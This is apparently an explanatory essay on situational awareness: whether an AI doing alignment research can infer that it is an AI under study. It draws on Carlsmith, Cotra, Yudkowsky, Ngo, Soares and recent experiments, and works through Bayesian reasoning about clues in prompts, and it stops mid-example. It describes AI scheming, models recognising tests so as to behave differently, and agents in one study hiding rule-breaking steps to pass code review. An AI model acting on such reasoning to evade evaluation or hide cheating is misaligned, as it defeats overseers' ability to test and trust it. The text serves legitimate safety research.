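# Whether a capable enough AI can always work out that it is an AI under study

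## What would an AI have to work out about itself?

In AI research, situational awareness is an AI's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to use that knowledge. A chatbot that can explain how companies train chatbots is situationally aware only if it can also apply that knowledge to itself, for instance by recognising that its current conversation is a test run by its developer.

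Many researchers hope to use AI systems for part of alignment research, which is the work of making such systems behave as their developers intend. Some of them would prefer an assistant that works on problems about AI without knowing that it is an AI or that people are studying it. Critics reply that this ignorance cannot last, because anything clever enough to do the work could infer its situation from the tasks, the style of the questions and general knowledge.

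### What a language model has to go on

These systems are mostly language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on chosen examples, and by rewarding outputs they like and penalising outputs they do not.

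When someone uses the model, it receives text and continues it. The text usually contains instructions from the company that runs the service, the user's messages, and any documents or search results the software adds. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer. Some models also take in images or sound, but none can explore the building it runs in, and a model remembers nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software keeps notes for it. So anything it concludes about itself has to come from what it learned in training or from its current input.

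A developer who wants to keep a model ignorant of what it is can leave any mention of AI out of its prompts, its training data, or both. An extreme case is the vintage model, a language model trained only on text from before a historical date, such as 1931, so its training data contains nothing about language models.

### Why anyone would want an assistant that does not know

The question matters mainly because of a worry about deception. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examined whether advanced AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. Carlsmith put the chance at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model of somewhat better than human ability, trained by standard methods. Situational awareness is one precondition for scheming, because an AI cannot game a training process it does not understand. Carlsmith thought that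 coding and some alignment work might not require situational awareness, and called avoiding it an important path to explore. But Carlsmith did not want to rely on this approach, partly because a sophisticated model may infer what its developers have tried to hide.

Safety testing is another reason. Developers test models before release, and a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) calls this a silent failure, in which the model passes the test and nobody learns that the test measured nothing. Recognising that an interaction is a test is called evaluation awareness. Being under study is broader and covers any case where people record, test or examine an AI's outputs.

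The most thorough version of the plan would remove the idea of a self. In 2019 Steven Byrnes proposed, in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a system that builds a model of the world in which nothing is marked as "me". To cure cancer, its operators would ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years, then try the therapy described in it. They could also ask the system to improve itself, if they phrased the request in the third person. Byrnes argued that a system with no idea that it is a computation running in the world has no self to preserve and no reason to manipulate anyone. A commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but objected that nobody knows how to build one, since a predictor often does better if it knows that it affects what it predicts. Byrnes took the objection seriously and described the post as brainstorming.

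### General and self-locating information

*Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) gave the term "situational awareness" its present sense, which covers a cluster of skills. An agent with these skills can, for example, make predictions about itself as distinct from the rest of the world, and understand the forces that shaped it and its position relative to others who hold power over it. Cotra placed these skills on a spectrum. Video game characters show no sign of them. Laboratory mice may have some sense of humans as separate creatures but no notion of an experiment. Dogs know they are less likely to be scolded if they steal food while nobody is looking, and schoolchildren draw subtler conclusions about their teachers.

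Working this out is an ability that does not require consciousness. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) stress that researchers can test for it through behavior and should not confuse it with awareness in the philosophical sense. For a language model, "know" and "conclude" are best read in this behavioral sense.

Carlsmith, adapting a distinction from the blogger José Luis Ricón, divides the required knowledge into two kinds. General information is true no matter who is thinking it, such as how developers train language models or which companies do so. Self-locating information identifies which thing in the world the reasoner is, such as "I am one of those models".

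Philosophers knew about the difference long before language models existed. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, then realising that the shopper was Perry. Perry had believed all along that some shopper was making a mess, but stopped to look in the cart only after thinking "it is me". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells another of Perry's cases, in which an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library, but still does not know who or where he is.

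Byrnes relied on the same gap, claiming that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective. The logic is hard to fault, but Lingens can also look around. If the account mentions a red staircase beside the philosophy shelves, and he looks up and sees one, he has learned something about where he is. A language model can similarly learn about its situation by comparing its prompt with what it knows about the kinds of text that language models receive.

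Berglund and colleagues define a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and understands that both kinds of knowledge are about itself. *self awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal*, a document written at OpenAI in July 2022, offers a way to tell whether a model meets the last condition. If a model learns that models with its name should do X, it meets the condition when it starts doing X rather than only storing the fact.

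The document includes a small trial. Its author gave text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, a passage about New South Wales and explained that the passage contained an extra word, which was "Human" if a human was reading it or "LLM" if it was being used to train a language model. The model inserted both words, and in the wrong place. The test was informal, and the author admits it was flawed because the text was a prompt, so neither description was true. Still, it shows that a model can follow a sentence about language models without treating the sentence as about itself.

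### A ladder of conclusions

"Knowing its situation" can mean many things, and researchers have not settled on a list. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) says that types of situational awareness still need to be classified. Here it helps to order the conclusions an AI could reach from general to specific.

| Conclusion | What the AI must tell apart | A clue that might help |
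|---|---|---|
| I am not a human being | People and machines | No body, and no yesterday to recall |
| I am a language model | Language models and other machines | All input arrives as text of a familiar kind |
| People record my outputs | Private and monitored use | Requests for answers in a form that software can read |
| This exchange is a test | Tests and real use | A tidy invented scenario with a checkable answer |
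| I am this model from this company | Rival models and versions | The date of the latest events it has read about |
| My weights are these, and my overseers check these things | Near-identical models and unseen procedures | Documents from inside the company |

Each conclusion takes more evidence than the one above it if the list is cumulative, meaning that an AI that reaches one conclusion has also reached all those before it. This is because a combined claim can never be more probable than any of its parts. The number of alternatives also grows down the list. Telling human from machine means choosing between two options, while picking out one model among 64 equally likely candidates takes as much information as six yes-or-no answers. The order can break if someone supplies a fact directly. For example, companies often put a model's name in its instructions, and the model can then identify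 its maker without being able to tell whether it is in a test.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) propose a different five-level ladder in *The Reasoning Trap*: recognising oneself as an AI, telling contexts such as testing and deployment apart, understanding one's training, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's own future, and modelling one's own behavior. They order the levels by danger, and the upper ones concern what a system does with its knowledge. More detailed knowledge is not always more dangerous. As Carlsmith notes, a model could in principle decide to play along with training "whoever it is", without knowing its company or the date. The middle of the table therefore probably matters most for safety.

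Sahoo and colleagues also give examples of how the reasoning might go. In one, an AI reasons that systems trained on human feedback produce outputs that match people's preferences, that it consistently produces such outputs, and that it was therefore likely trained on human feedback. They label this *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", but the argument runs from B to A. Both premises would also hold for an obliging human being, who was not trained this way. The inference may still be sensible, but it is abduction, the choice of the best available explanation, and its strength depends on the rival explanations.

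Most of what people call "deducing" one's situation is weighing evidence that makes one hypothesis more or less probable. The natural measure of a clue's strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose a reasoner thinks it is ten times more likely to be a person than a language model, then finds a clue that is thirty times more probable if it is a language model. The odds are now three to one that it is a language model. A clue that is equally probable either way has a ratio of one and leaves the odds the same.

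### Three meanings of "can deduce"

People who disagree about whether an AI can work out its situation may mean different things by "can". One may mean that an ideal reasoner with the same information would reach the right answer, another that the model gets it right when asked, and a third that the model reaches the conclusion unprompted during other work.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability, being able to do something, from propensity, tending to do it. The gap between answering when asked and concluding unprompted is an example of this difference. Ngo and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that use information about themselves without being specifically prompted to, though they regard prompted success as a step in that direction.

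Measuring whether a model can recognise a test is comparatively easy. Researchers can add a question to a transcript asking whether it comes from a test, and models already answer this well. Researchers often report the results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real interaction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the question itself raises the possibility of a test, and thinking of that possibility unprompted may have been the hard part. Summerfield and colleagues recall Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic while its trainer unknowingly signalled when to stop stamping.

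Propensity is harder to measure because a model may recognise a test without saying so. The usual sign is verbalised awareness, where the model states in its reasoning or answer that it thinks it is being tested. Sahoo and colleagues point out that post-training can penalise only the awareness a model expresses, so it may teach the model not to express it.

A model can make a correct, unprompted statement about itself without understanding it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on situational awareness as conflicted, largely because studies do not separate self-knowledge from pattern recognition. A model may recognise a public test because it memorised the questions, or describe itself correctly because post-training taught it the phrase. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this explanation, and argues that if "I am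 GPT-4" fits into a model's behaviour as coherently as real understanding would, real understanding should be the default hypothesis. The dispute matters less for public tests, because a test is spoiled even if the model recognises it only from memory. Memory would be much less help with a new research problem that the model's developers had carefully disguised.

### Two claims that need different arguments

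The objection to the ignorant assistant has a strong version and a restricted one. The strong version claims that any capable enough reasoner, in any surroundings, can work out that it is an AI under study. The restricted version claims this only of an AI that can do useful alignment research, if it has the information it needs for that work.

The claim that a capable enough AI can always work out that it is under study is false if even one possible arrangement would prevent the AI from finding out. Greater intelligence alone does not obviously help the AI find out. Sahoo and colleagues offer a theorem that improving a system's reasoning about the outside world never lowers its situational awareness and, with enough improvement, raises it. But they assume that the system already holds some premises about itself, so the theorem does not apply in surroundings that provide none.

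The restricted claim holds only if alignment research requires information that would reveal to an AI that it is an AI under study. Cotra argued along these lines about a model able to automate science, including machine learning research. Cotra thought such a model would find "I am a machine learning model" about as obvious as that dropped objects fall, and that censoring every clue would destroy much of its economic value. Most of that argument concerns a company that doesn't attempt concealment, so it is better evidence about what happens by default than about what a determined developer could prevent. The restricted claim would fail if someone found a useful piece of alignment research, perhaps a self-contained mathematical problem, that an AI could solve from inputs equally probable whether or not it was an AI under study. Such inputs would also keep an AI ignorant more reliably than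 counting on it not to ask itself the question, since a later, more inquisitive model given the same inputs would find no further evidence.

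## Why might skill at alignment research bring self-knowledge with it?

The argument that an AI cannot do useful alignment research and stay ignorant of what it is has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Useful alignment research takes detailed knowledge of how people train and test AIs.
2. The tasks carry marks of who is supposed to do them, and why.
3. A good researcher connects facts like these.
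4. So a good researcher can reach the conclusion "this describes me".

Premise 1 is about knowledge, premise 2 about evidence and premise 3 about habits of thought, and the argument needs all three. A historian of computing could know exactly how companies train language models, and be very good at connecting facts, without ever concluding "this describes me", because the historian has a body and a childhood. The conclusion is only that the researcher can work this out. Whether an AI would do so unprompted, in the middle of other work, also depends on its propensities.

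Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied some of the reasoning behind this argument. But they argued mainly that alignment research requires dangerous kinds of thinking. Being dangerous in their sense is different from knowing that one is an AI, and an AI could have either property without the other.

### Knowledge that is hard to withhold

Cotra made the fullest case for the premise about knowledge by imagining a company that trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. That includes machine learning research, so Alex designs architectures and training programmes for models much like itself, writes the code that scores their outputs, and builds the web pages that human raters use. Cotra argued that Alex could not automate all this without a coherent understanding of the whole training process. Alex's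 own training would also contain redundant clues, so removing some would leave others that support the same conclusion.

Yudkowsky has said that an AI that solves alignment for us must be able to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He added game theory, computer security and detailed thought about how AIs fail in an interview quoted in Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He picked these topics because an AI that masters them can do a lot of harm. But they would also help an AI recognise its own situation, since an AI that knows how people design tests for AIs knows what such a test looks like.

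Carlsmith worries that a model may infer facts its developers have left out of its training data, and this worry gets more serious as models improve. Suppose a developer deletes every description of training on human ratings but keeps the papers about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. A weak model learns only that chatbots do this, but a stronger one may work out what sort of training would produce the habit, and so reconstruct the method the developer tried to hide.

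Carlsmith thought the same probably holds for self-locating information, but was less sure. Internet text contains a great deal about language models in general but much less about the particular model learning from it. It is also unclear whether learning to predict text gives a model much reason to form a concept of itself.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, considered the general problem of building an AI that does not model some chosen part of reality. One example is a very good mathematician that must never know whether 333 is prime. The mathematician could find the answer in many ways through ordinary arithmetic. The digits of 333 add up to nine, which means that nine divides it. Multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1 also gives 333, which shows that 3 is a factor. To prevent such discoveries, the designers would have to stop the mathematician from using ordinary rules whenever 333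 turned up, which would make it worse at arithmetic.

The other example is an AI that is good at predicting everything except what is in your basement. Yudkowsky expected simple attempts to build one to fail, because the AI would construct something that was not technically a model of the basement but did the same job. If the house hums at night and has a large electricity bill, the AI needs something to explain the hum and the bill. An AI whose designers forbid it to think about itself might likewise end up with a detailed model of "whatever writes these answers".

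Self-knowledge is more like knowing what is in the basement than knowing whether 333 is prime. A mathematician can work out whether 333 is prime from the rules of arithmetic alone, but no amount of general knowledge about AIs is enough for an AI to conclude "I am an AI". It can discover that fact, like the contents of the basement, only through effects it can observe, and a basement that made no noise and used no electricity could stay secret from a very clever predictor. So the 333 example is a good reason to expect an AI to recover general facts about how people train AIs, but a weaker reason to expect it to recover facts about itself.

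Yudkowsky also conceded that an exclusion may only need to be good enough for its practical purpose. It need not combine complete ignorance of one thing with the best possible predictions about everything else. A developer who accepts some loss of research skill in return for more ignorance is asking for something easier than the mathematician.

### Red cars and blue cars

In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed AI-driven alignment research online with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo hoped that AIs could help people solve alignment before any AI became able and inclined to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that this would mean operating AIs in an extremely dangerous regime. He thought people underestimate the danger because tasks that look quite different to us can have a lot in common. A system that learns to drive red cars very well will also have the basic ability to drive blue ones,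 even if it only ever trains on red ones. Similarly, people prove theorems with brains that evolved for things like chipping handaxes and dealing with other people.

Ngo thought an AI trained to prove theorems might become far better at it than any human without having goals about the outside world. He thought it might understand mathematics more deeply than people do while understanding little else, except perhaps some other sciences. Yudkowsky did not rule this out, and said that if machine-readable proofs alone could save the world, building such a system would immediately become the main direction for research. But he thought solving alignment was very different from proving theorems. A machine can check a proof, but people have to read and judge scientific results. Scientists also have to form hypotheses about the real world, and often have to design experiments to distinguish between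 them.

Ngo then said he thought people could plausibly build an agent that does good scientific work while hardly knowing that it is an AI or that anyone is training it. Yudkowsky answered that doing science involves inferring the causes of one's sensory experience. An astronomer who gets a strange reading has to work out whether it comes from the star or the telescope, which means thinking about the instrument and how the data arrived. An AI with the same habit might ask where its prompts come from.

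Ngo responded that "sensory experience" covers very different things, such as video and sound from a body that one is steering and a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider. An AI could look for the cause of a pattern in the file without asking how the file reached it. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that an AI that only analysed observations it had no hand in producing might be less dangerous than one doing active science, but did not know of any way to save the world with that ability alone.

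Yudkowsky also distinguished between whether an AI has to model itself to do science and whether developers will have built something so close to modelling itself that it could stumble across the ability, especially if self-modelling was even slightly useful. The car comparison addresses the second question. Yudkowsky said that a system can drive red cars without ever having driven a blue one, or needing to. So the comparison supports the claim that self-knowledge would be within easy reach of a good AI scientist, but leaves open whether the AI would acquire it.

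Ngo doubted that such an accident was likely. Nearly every organism has some built-in model of itself, but Ngo expected an AI to acquire one only if its training strongly encouraged it. Ngo compared this with memory. An agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week, because it had never needed to remember for longer. Yudkowsky was not reassured by such limits and cited Transformer-XL, a language model that, as Yudkowsky recalled, was trained on about 380 tokens (pieces of words) at a time and could then handle about 4,000.

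A year later Ngo and colleagues wrote that they expected the most capable systems to get better at identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to themselves. This is compatible with Ngo's 2021 position, which described what developers could build if they kept the training narrow, because the later prediction is about systems that have to perform well on a range of real-world tasks.

### Asking what one is doing, and why

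Soares's argument concerns habits of thought. It comes from an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky summarised the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and Soares reviewed the summary.

The two imagined a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 that has learned to predict text extremely well. A small amount of further training then teaches it to imitate one alignment researcher, Alice. Suppose Alice is working out what each neuron in a network does. While she moves from one neuron to the next, the model can predict her by following a simple pattern. Once she has finished the last neuron and has to think about how they fit together, the model has no earlier example to copy. A model without the right habits would start "ambling around", perhaps by decoding the first neuron again. In Soares's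 view, a model that carried on successfully would have to do what Alice does, which includes repeatedly asking what she is trying to do and why.

Soares worried about how these questions would affect an AI's goals. People who reflect on their aims sometimes change them, and an AI that reflects a great deal might settle on aims that its developers never intended. By then it would also have learned to remove obstacles and gain resources for whatever it was aiming at. Soares was about 85% confident in the overall argument. The self-modification involved, Soares explained in a footnote, is the kind that people go through when research leads them to think in new ways, and does not require the AI to understand or rewrite its own code. The argument therefore hardly depends on the AI knowing that it is an AI, and Soares's model could develop dangerous goals while still believing it was Alice.

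Still, an AI that keeps asking what it is doing and why seems close to asking who wants it done. How close depends on where the purpose of the task lies. A commenter on Karnofsky's summary described spending several weeks of mathematical research trying to show that certain probability distributions must take a specific form, and eventually becoming convinced that they need not. The next step was to ask why the result had seemed worth having, and to look for a more general form that would serve most of the same purposes. An AI could take this step without considering itself at all, because it would only have to know what the result was for.

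In other cases, only the person who set the task knows its purpose. Soares described moments when the researcher's instructions do not specify what to do next. A sensible employee would then think about what the boss wanted. If someone asks an AI to make a model more honest, it has to decide whether they care about white lies or only about serious deception, and it will decide better if it has some idea of who they are and how they plan to use the answer. A vague task therefore gives an AI much more practical reason to examine the marks described in the premise about evidence than a precise task does, such as proving or refuting a conjecture.

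### From the skill to the conclusion

An AI with every skill the argument attributes to it could read a record of an experiment and say what kind of system the experimenters were studying and what they feared finding. To conclude "this describes me", it would still need evidence about its own situation, and it would have to treat that situation as something to explain.

Skill at alignment research may not bring self-knowledge, because the evidence may be missing. An expert on handwriting could recognise one of their own letters, but not if someone had typed it. Similarly, skill at working out how people trained a system does not create clues, so it cannot help an AI whose inputs would look the same if it were a human colleague. Real research tasks are unlikely to be that uninformative, and how fast small clues add up can be calculated.

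An AI may also have the relevant facts and fail to apply them. Cotra noted that GPT-3 had learned that language models and OpenAI exist, yet could not consistently predict text describing its own architecture and training. Berglund and colleagues studied an ability that helps with this problem, which they call sophisticated out-of-context reasoning. A model does this when it uses facts from a document in its training data to respond to a prompt that does not contain them. For example, it might pass a safety test on the first try, without examples in the prompt, because its training data described the test. Research often depends on noticing that something read long ago applies to the current problem, so a good researcher would plausibly be good at this. It is less obvious that such a researcher would apply this skill to itself, since it can spend years explaining other things without treating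 its own existence as something to explain.

The habit of reflection could even mislead a model that imitates Alice. To predict her well, the model needs to represent her beliefs about herself, including her correct belief that she is a human who studies AIs. If the model reflected as Alice does, it would reach the same belief about itself, unless it noticed something in its circumstances that did not fit. Without such evidence, it would be an excellent alignment researcher that wrongly believed it was human, and more of Alice's skill would not correct the mistake.

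In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train an "actress" to simulate him successfully without her becoming dangerous, because a mind able to do that would already have started to reflect on itself. If so, the actress would presumably notice sooner or later that she was acting. But the remark is a prediction, and it depends on the claim in question, that a mind that thinks like a reflective person will discover the truth about itself.

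### Could the work do without it?

Carlsmith's 2023 report gives examples of work that clearly requires self-knowledge and of alignment work that might not. A robot butler has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, and it has to understand its own abilities to judge which chores it can manage. Much of this also applies to a disembodied assistant that answers email and makes appointments. The alignment work that might not require self-knowledge includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and fixing security flaws.

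GPT-4 was some evidence at the time that an AI can be skilled without self-knowledge. People who doubted that it understood its own situation had to accept that it could still do many sophisticated tasks, so perhaps later models could do harder ones without that understanding. Newer assistants are less useful as evidence because their developers usually teach them what they are, so they have both the skill and the self-knowledge whether or not one requires the other.

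Carlsmith expected advanced systems to become situationally aware unless developers made an active and informed effort to prevent it. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that keeping an AI from any exposure to psychology, game theory, computer security or writing about alignment would mean departing substantially from the usual pretraining on internet text. Carlsmith thought the extra risk of having AIs engage with these topics was worth taking, because automated alignment research could matter so much. This is a judgment about what is practical, so a developer willing to use a very different training process might still get useful work from a more ignorant AI.

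Karnofsky disagreed with Soares, and thought an AI could do alignment research of any quality while being "dumb in many ways" and not especially reflective. Karnofsky based this on a personal sense of how creative work happens, and on the impression, which Karnofsky was very unsure of, that several machine learning researchers had understood Soares's intuition and rejected it. The commenter with the failed proof agreed that researchers must be able to step back and ask why they wanted something, but considered this less central to research than Soares does. In the commenter's experience, the slow part is finding useful partial models among an enormous number of possibilities.

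Karnofsky also proposed that Soares's view should change if AIs trained much as they were in 2023 did really useful alignment research while still seeming silly in important ways or showing few signs of reflection. An AI would have to be the top contributor to a paper about as impressive as the weaker entries on a list of respected alignment work. The paper would also have to show that the AI could wrestle with the problem, not just exploit a trick. Soares was less hopeful about getting a clear signal, because people have often put their faith in alignment work that Soares considers obviously hopeless.

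*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) offers partial evidence. It describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and revised them based on benchmark scores. Experienced human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten kinds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven, and it took them 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

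This gives Karnofsky some support, because the agents produced useful alignment research largely by trial and error. But Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because existing benchmarks can measure success on them. The agents started with a defined problem and a score to improve, so they had little need to ask what the work was ultimately for. Soares expects reflection to become necessary when no such score exists.

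The set-up also shows how much an AI researcher may learn about its situation from its normal work. Each agent's briefing describes the misbehaviour, names the benchmarks and lists the rules that a monitoring program enforces. One rule forbids training the small model on data distilled (roughly, copied) from the agent itself or from any frontier model. From this the agent can learn, more or less directly, that it is a model whose outputs others could train on. It also learns that something is checking its code, and a few agents acted on this. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and in some of those the agent hid a step that broke the rules so that its method would pass the review.

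The developers could probably have hidden much of this. A human contractor could work from the same list of benchmarks and would expect someone to review the code. The ban on copied data could be enforced by software that never mentions the agent. The developers had no reason to hide these things, because they were not trying to keep the agents ignorant. A better test would give a briefing written for a human contractor to agents that had not learned what they are. If they did as well as the informed agents, that would show that this kind of research does not require self-knowledge, although the agents might still acquire it along the way.

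## How can a stream of questions reveal that the reader is an AI?

Suppose an AI does not know what it is, and a developer briefs it as they would a human contractor. The briefing describes a chatbot that misbehaves, lists some benchmarks and asks for ideas, and more questions follow each day. The AI may know a great deal about language models, but so does the contractor. To conclude that it is an AI, it has to connect this knowledge with something it can observe about itself.

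### From "a model is reading this" to "I am a model"

Perry describes two lost campers who trust the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. They could give the same answers on a true-or-false exam about the guidebook, and would differ only on a sentence like "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me". Likewise, an AI and a human researcher who had studied the same textbooks could agree on every sentence about how companies build language models and differ only on "I am a language model".

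A person may hold a true belief about themselves without realising that it is about them. In a variation on the sugar trail, Perry imagines mirrors at both ends of the supermarket counter. He sees a shopper in the mirror, does not recognise his own reflection, and correctly thinks "he is making a mess". The belief is about Perry, but it would only make him walk faster to catch the shopper. An AI that read a log of its own work could similarly judge that the system in the log was a language model under test, without realising that the log was its own.

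Lewis (1979) argued in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to themselves the property of living in a world where it does. Everyone in such a world has that property, but only some of them have the property of standing in aisle five of a library. Lewis imagined two gods who know every general fact about their world. Both know that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and that the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is.

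Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, is better placed because, as Lewis points out, he already has one belief about himself, that he is seeing certain things. If his reading convinces him that exactly one person in the world is seeing those things, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, he can work out who he is.

An AI can reason in the same way:

1. I am reading text with certain features.
2. Most readers of text with those features are AIs.
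3. So I am probably an AI.

The AI needs less than Lingens does, because its description can fit more than one reader. If a thousand copies of a model receive the same text, none of them can tell which copy it is, but each can conclude that it is probably a model.

The word "I" in the first step matters in practice. The grading instructions in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) distinguish between two thoughts a model might express in its reasoning: that a question comes from a test or looks like a test question, and that the user may be testing the model. A tutor helping a student with an old exam paper knows that the questions come from a test but doesn't think the student is testing the tutor.

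### What the reader can observe

Five kinds of features in a stream of questions might reveal that the reader is an AI. Each also has an explanation consistent with a human reader, and the more plausible that explanation is, the weaker the clue.

| Kind of clue | Example | Why a human might see it too |
|---|---|---|
| What is asked | Hundreds of unrelated puzzles with known answers | Companies also pay people to do repetitive tasks |
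| How it is phrased and laid out | Multiple-choice options, made-up websites | School exams look much the same |
| What is missing | No body, no memory of yesterday, no name | Work messages rarely mention such things |
| Quirks in one's own output | One sentence repeated many times | People make copying mistakes, though seldom this one |
| What one has learned | An enormous mass of web pages, mostly recent | A person can also read a lot online |

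Researchers have mostly studied how models use phrasing and layout to recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models whether prompts came from a test or from real use, and had them explain their answers. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or inputs that looked artificial, such as mock websites. At around twelve billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%. Most of the larger models' other reasons were that they remembered the benchmark or could infer the question's purpose.

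When Singh and Chaudhary had a program rewrite 200 prompts to remove the telltale features, the models changed their verdict from "test" to "real use" about 48% of the time on average, so the features did affect the answers. The models' explanations alone would not establish this, because a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer. The features are weaker evidence that the reader is an AI than that it is being tested, since people take multiple-choice tests too.

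The style of the questions can also reveal who is asking. The pseudonymous AI researcher janus reported giving the base version of GPT-4, which had only been pretrained, a prompt that did not mention the online forum LessWrong. When the model guessed who wrote it, it gave substantial probability only to people who comment on LessWrong. Many of them write about AI safety, so a reader who can tell that the author is one of them has reason to suspect that the questions are part of a study of AI.

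The best clues ought to be the things that are missing. Almost every human contractor can remember yesterday, so a reader that cannot has strong evidence that it is not one. But the prompt does not mention this missing memory, so the reader has to look for it, and a language model that looks may make one up. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked a small chatbot 25 times to write a diary entry as itself, and 24 of the entries described a human day, with walks by a river or a jog through the park. A model that invents memories this easily will not notice that it has none of yesterday. Šekrst's model had only about a billion parameters, and larger assistants may do better.

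### When GPT-3 began to repeat itself

The best-known case of a model noticing its own quirks is GPT-3, which sometimes got stuck repeating the same words. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* explains that GPT-3's training data included internet discussions of its predecessor, GPT-2, and that many samples of endless repetition came from those discussions. So GPT-3 sometimes ended a loop by saying that the text was an example of a language model's output. In one sample, it wrote "and" on line after line and then continued, "This essay discusses how to use GPT-2, a large probability language model."

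The loop was a good clue, because text that repeats like this is much more likely to come from a language model than from a person. But GPT-3 was continuing a document, and the most natural continuation was a comment on where the loop came from. Like Perry's thought about the shopper in the mirror, the comment may have been only a correct description that happened to apply to GPT-3 itself. GPT-3 also named the wrong model. janus expected such mistakes to be common because a model's training data is mostly about earlier models, although the prompt may contain evidence about which version is writing. janus also warned that every public discussion of such quirks makes it easier for later models to recognise themselves.

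Errors can start the same process in fiction. If GPT-3 gave a character in a Victorian story a mobile phone, the phone became part of the text it had to continue, and it sometimes did so by having the characters wonder whether they were in a dream or a simulation. According to Astral Codex Ten, the most striking of these stories came from a tool that let janus choose among many possible continuations at each step, so they show what GPT-3 could write rather than what it usually wrote.

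A model can treat a quirk in a text as evidence about itself only if it knows that it wrote the text. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing the same passage in a conversation as the model's own message, as the user's message or as part of the operator's instructions, then asking who had written it. Seven of 25 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) reliably recognised their own messages.

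Li and colleagues found that 13 of the models, including all seven successful ones, represented their own messages differently from everyone else's. They then edited this internal marker in six of the seven. When they replaced it with the marker for a user's message, the models stopped claiming their own messages. The models also became more likely to claim a user's message as their own if it was given their marker.

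The models in this experiment relied on the label that the chat software attaches to each message rather than recognising their own style, and the passage did not have to be something the model had written. A developer who relabelled an AI's earlier answers as someone else's might therefore prevent the AI from learning anything about itself from their quirks. The ability was also almost unrelated to scores on graduate-level science questions.

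A model may find some clues during training. Berglund and colleagues suggested, in a discussion they called speculative, that a model might notice that most of its documents come from American websites of the 2020s. This is a strange sample of everything people have written, but an expected one if the reader is a certain kind of language model. A model might also find text by similar models unusually easy to predict.

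In another of their examples, a model could match a description to an observation, as Lingens does. Developers often delete documents that overlap too much with others. Suppose a paper in the training data says that the developers removed any document sharing 2,000 consecutive tokens with another. If a document has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, the next token must be different. A model that applied the paper to its own reading could predict that difference. But it could also learn the pattern from many examples, without suspecting that the paper was about its own training data.

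### Adding up the evidence

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) presents the standard method for combining evidence in terms of odds. The odds after seeing the evidence (the posterior odds) equal the odds before seeing it (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For example, if a test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a positive result is three times as probable for a sick patient, so the likelihood ratio is 3. In a group with one sick patient for every four healthy ones, a positive result raises the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%.

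For an AI that is unsure whether it is an AI or a human contractor, the rule is:

P(AI | clues) / P(human | clues) = [P(AI) / P(human)] × [P(clues | AI) / P(clues | human)]

P(AI | clues) is the probability that the reader is an AI, given the clues. If the clues are independent, meaning each is equally informative whether or not the reader has seen the others, the reader can multiply their likelihood ratios.

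Suppose an AI starts out thinking it is a hundred times more likely to be a human contractor than an AI. It then notices that its tasks arrive without a break, require answers in a format that software can read, and all follow the same rigid template.

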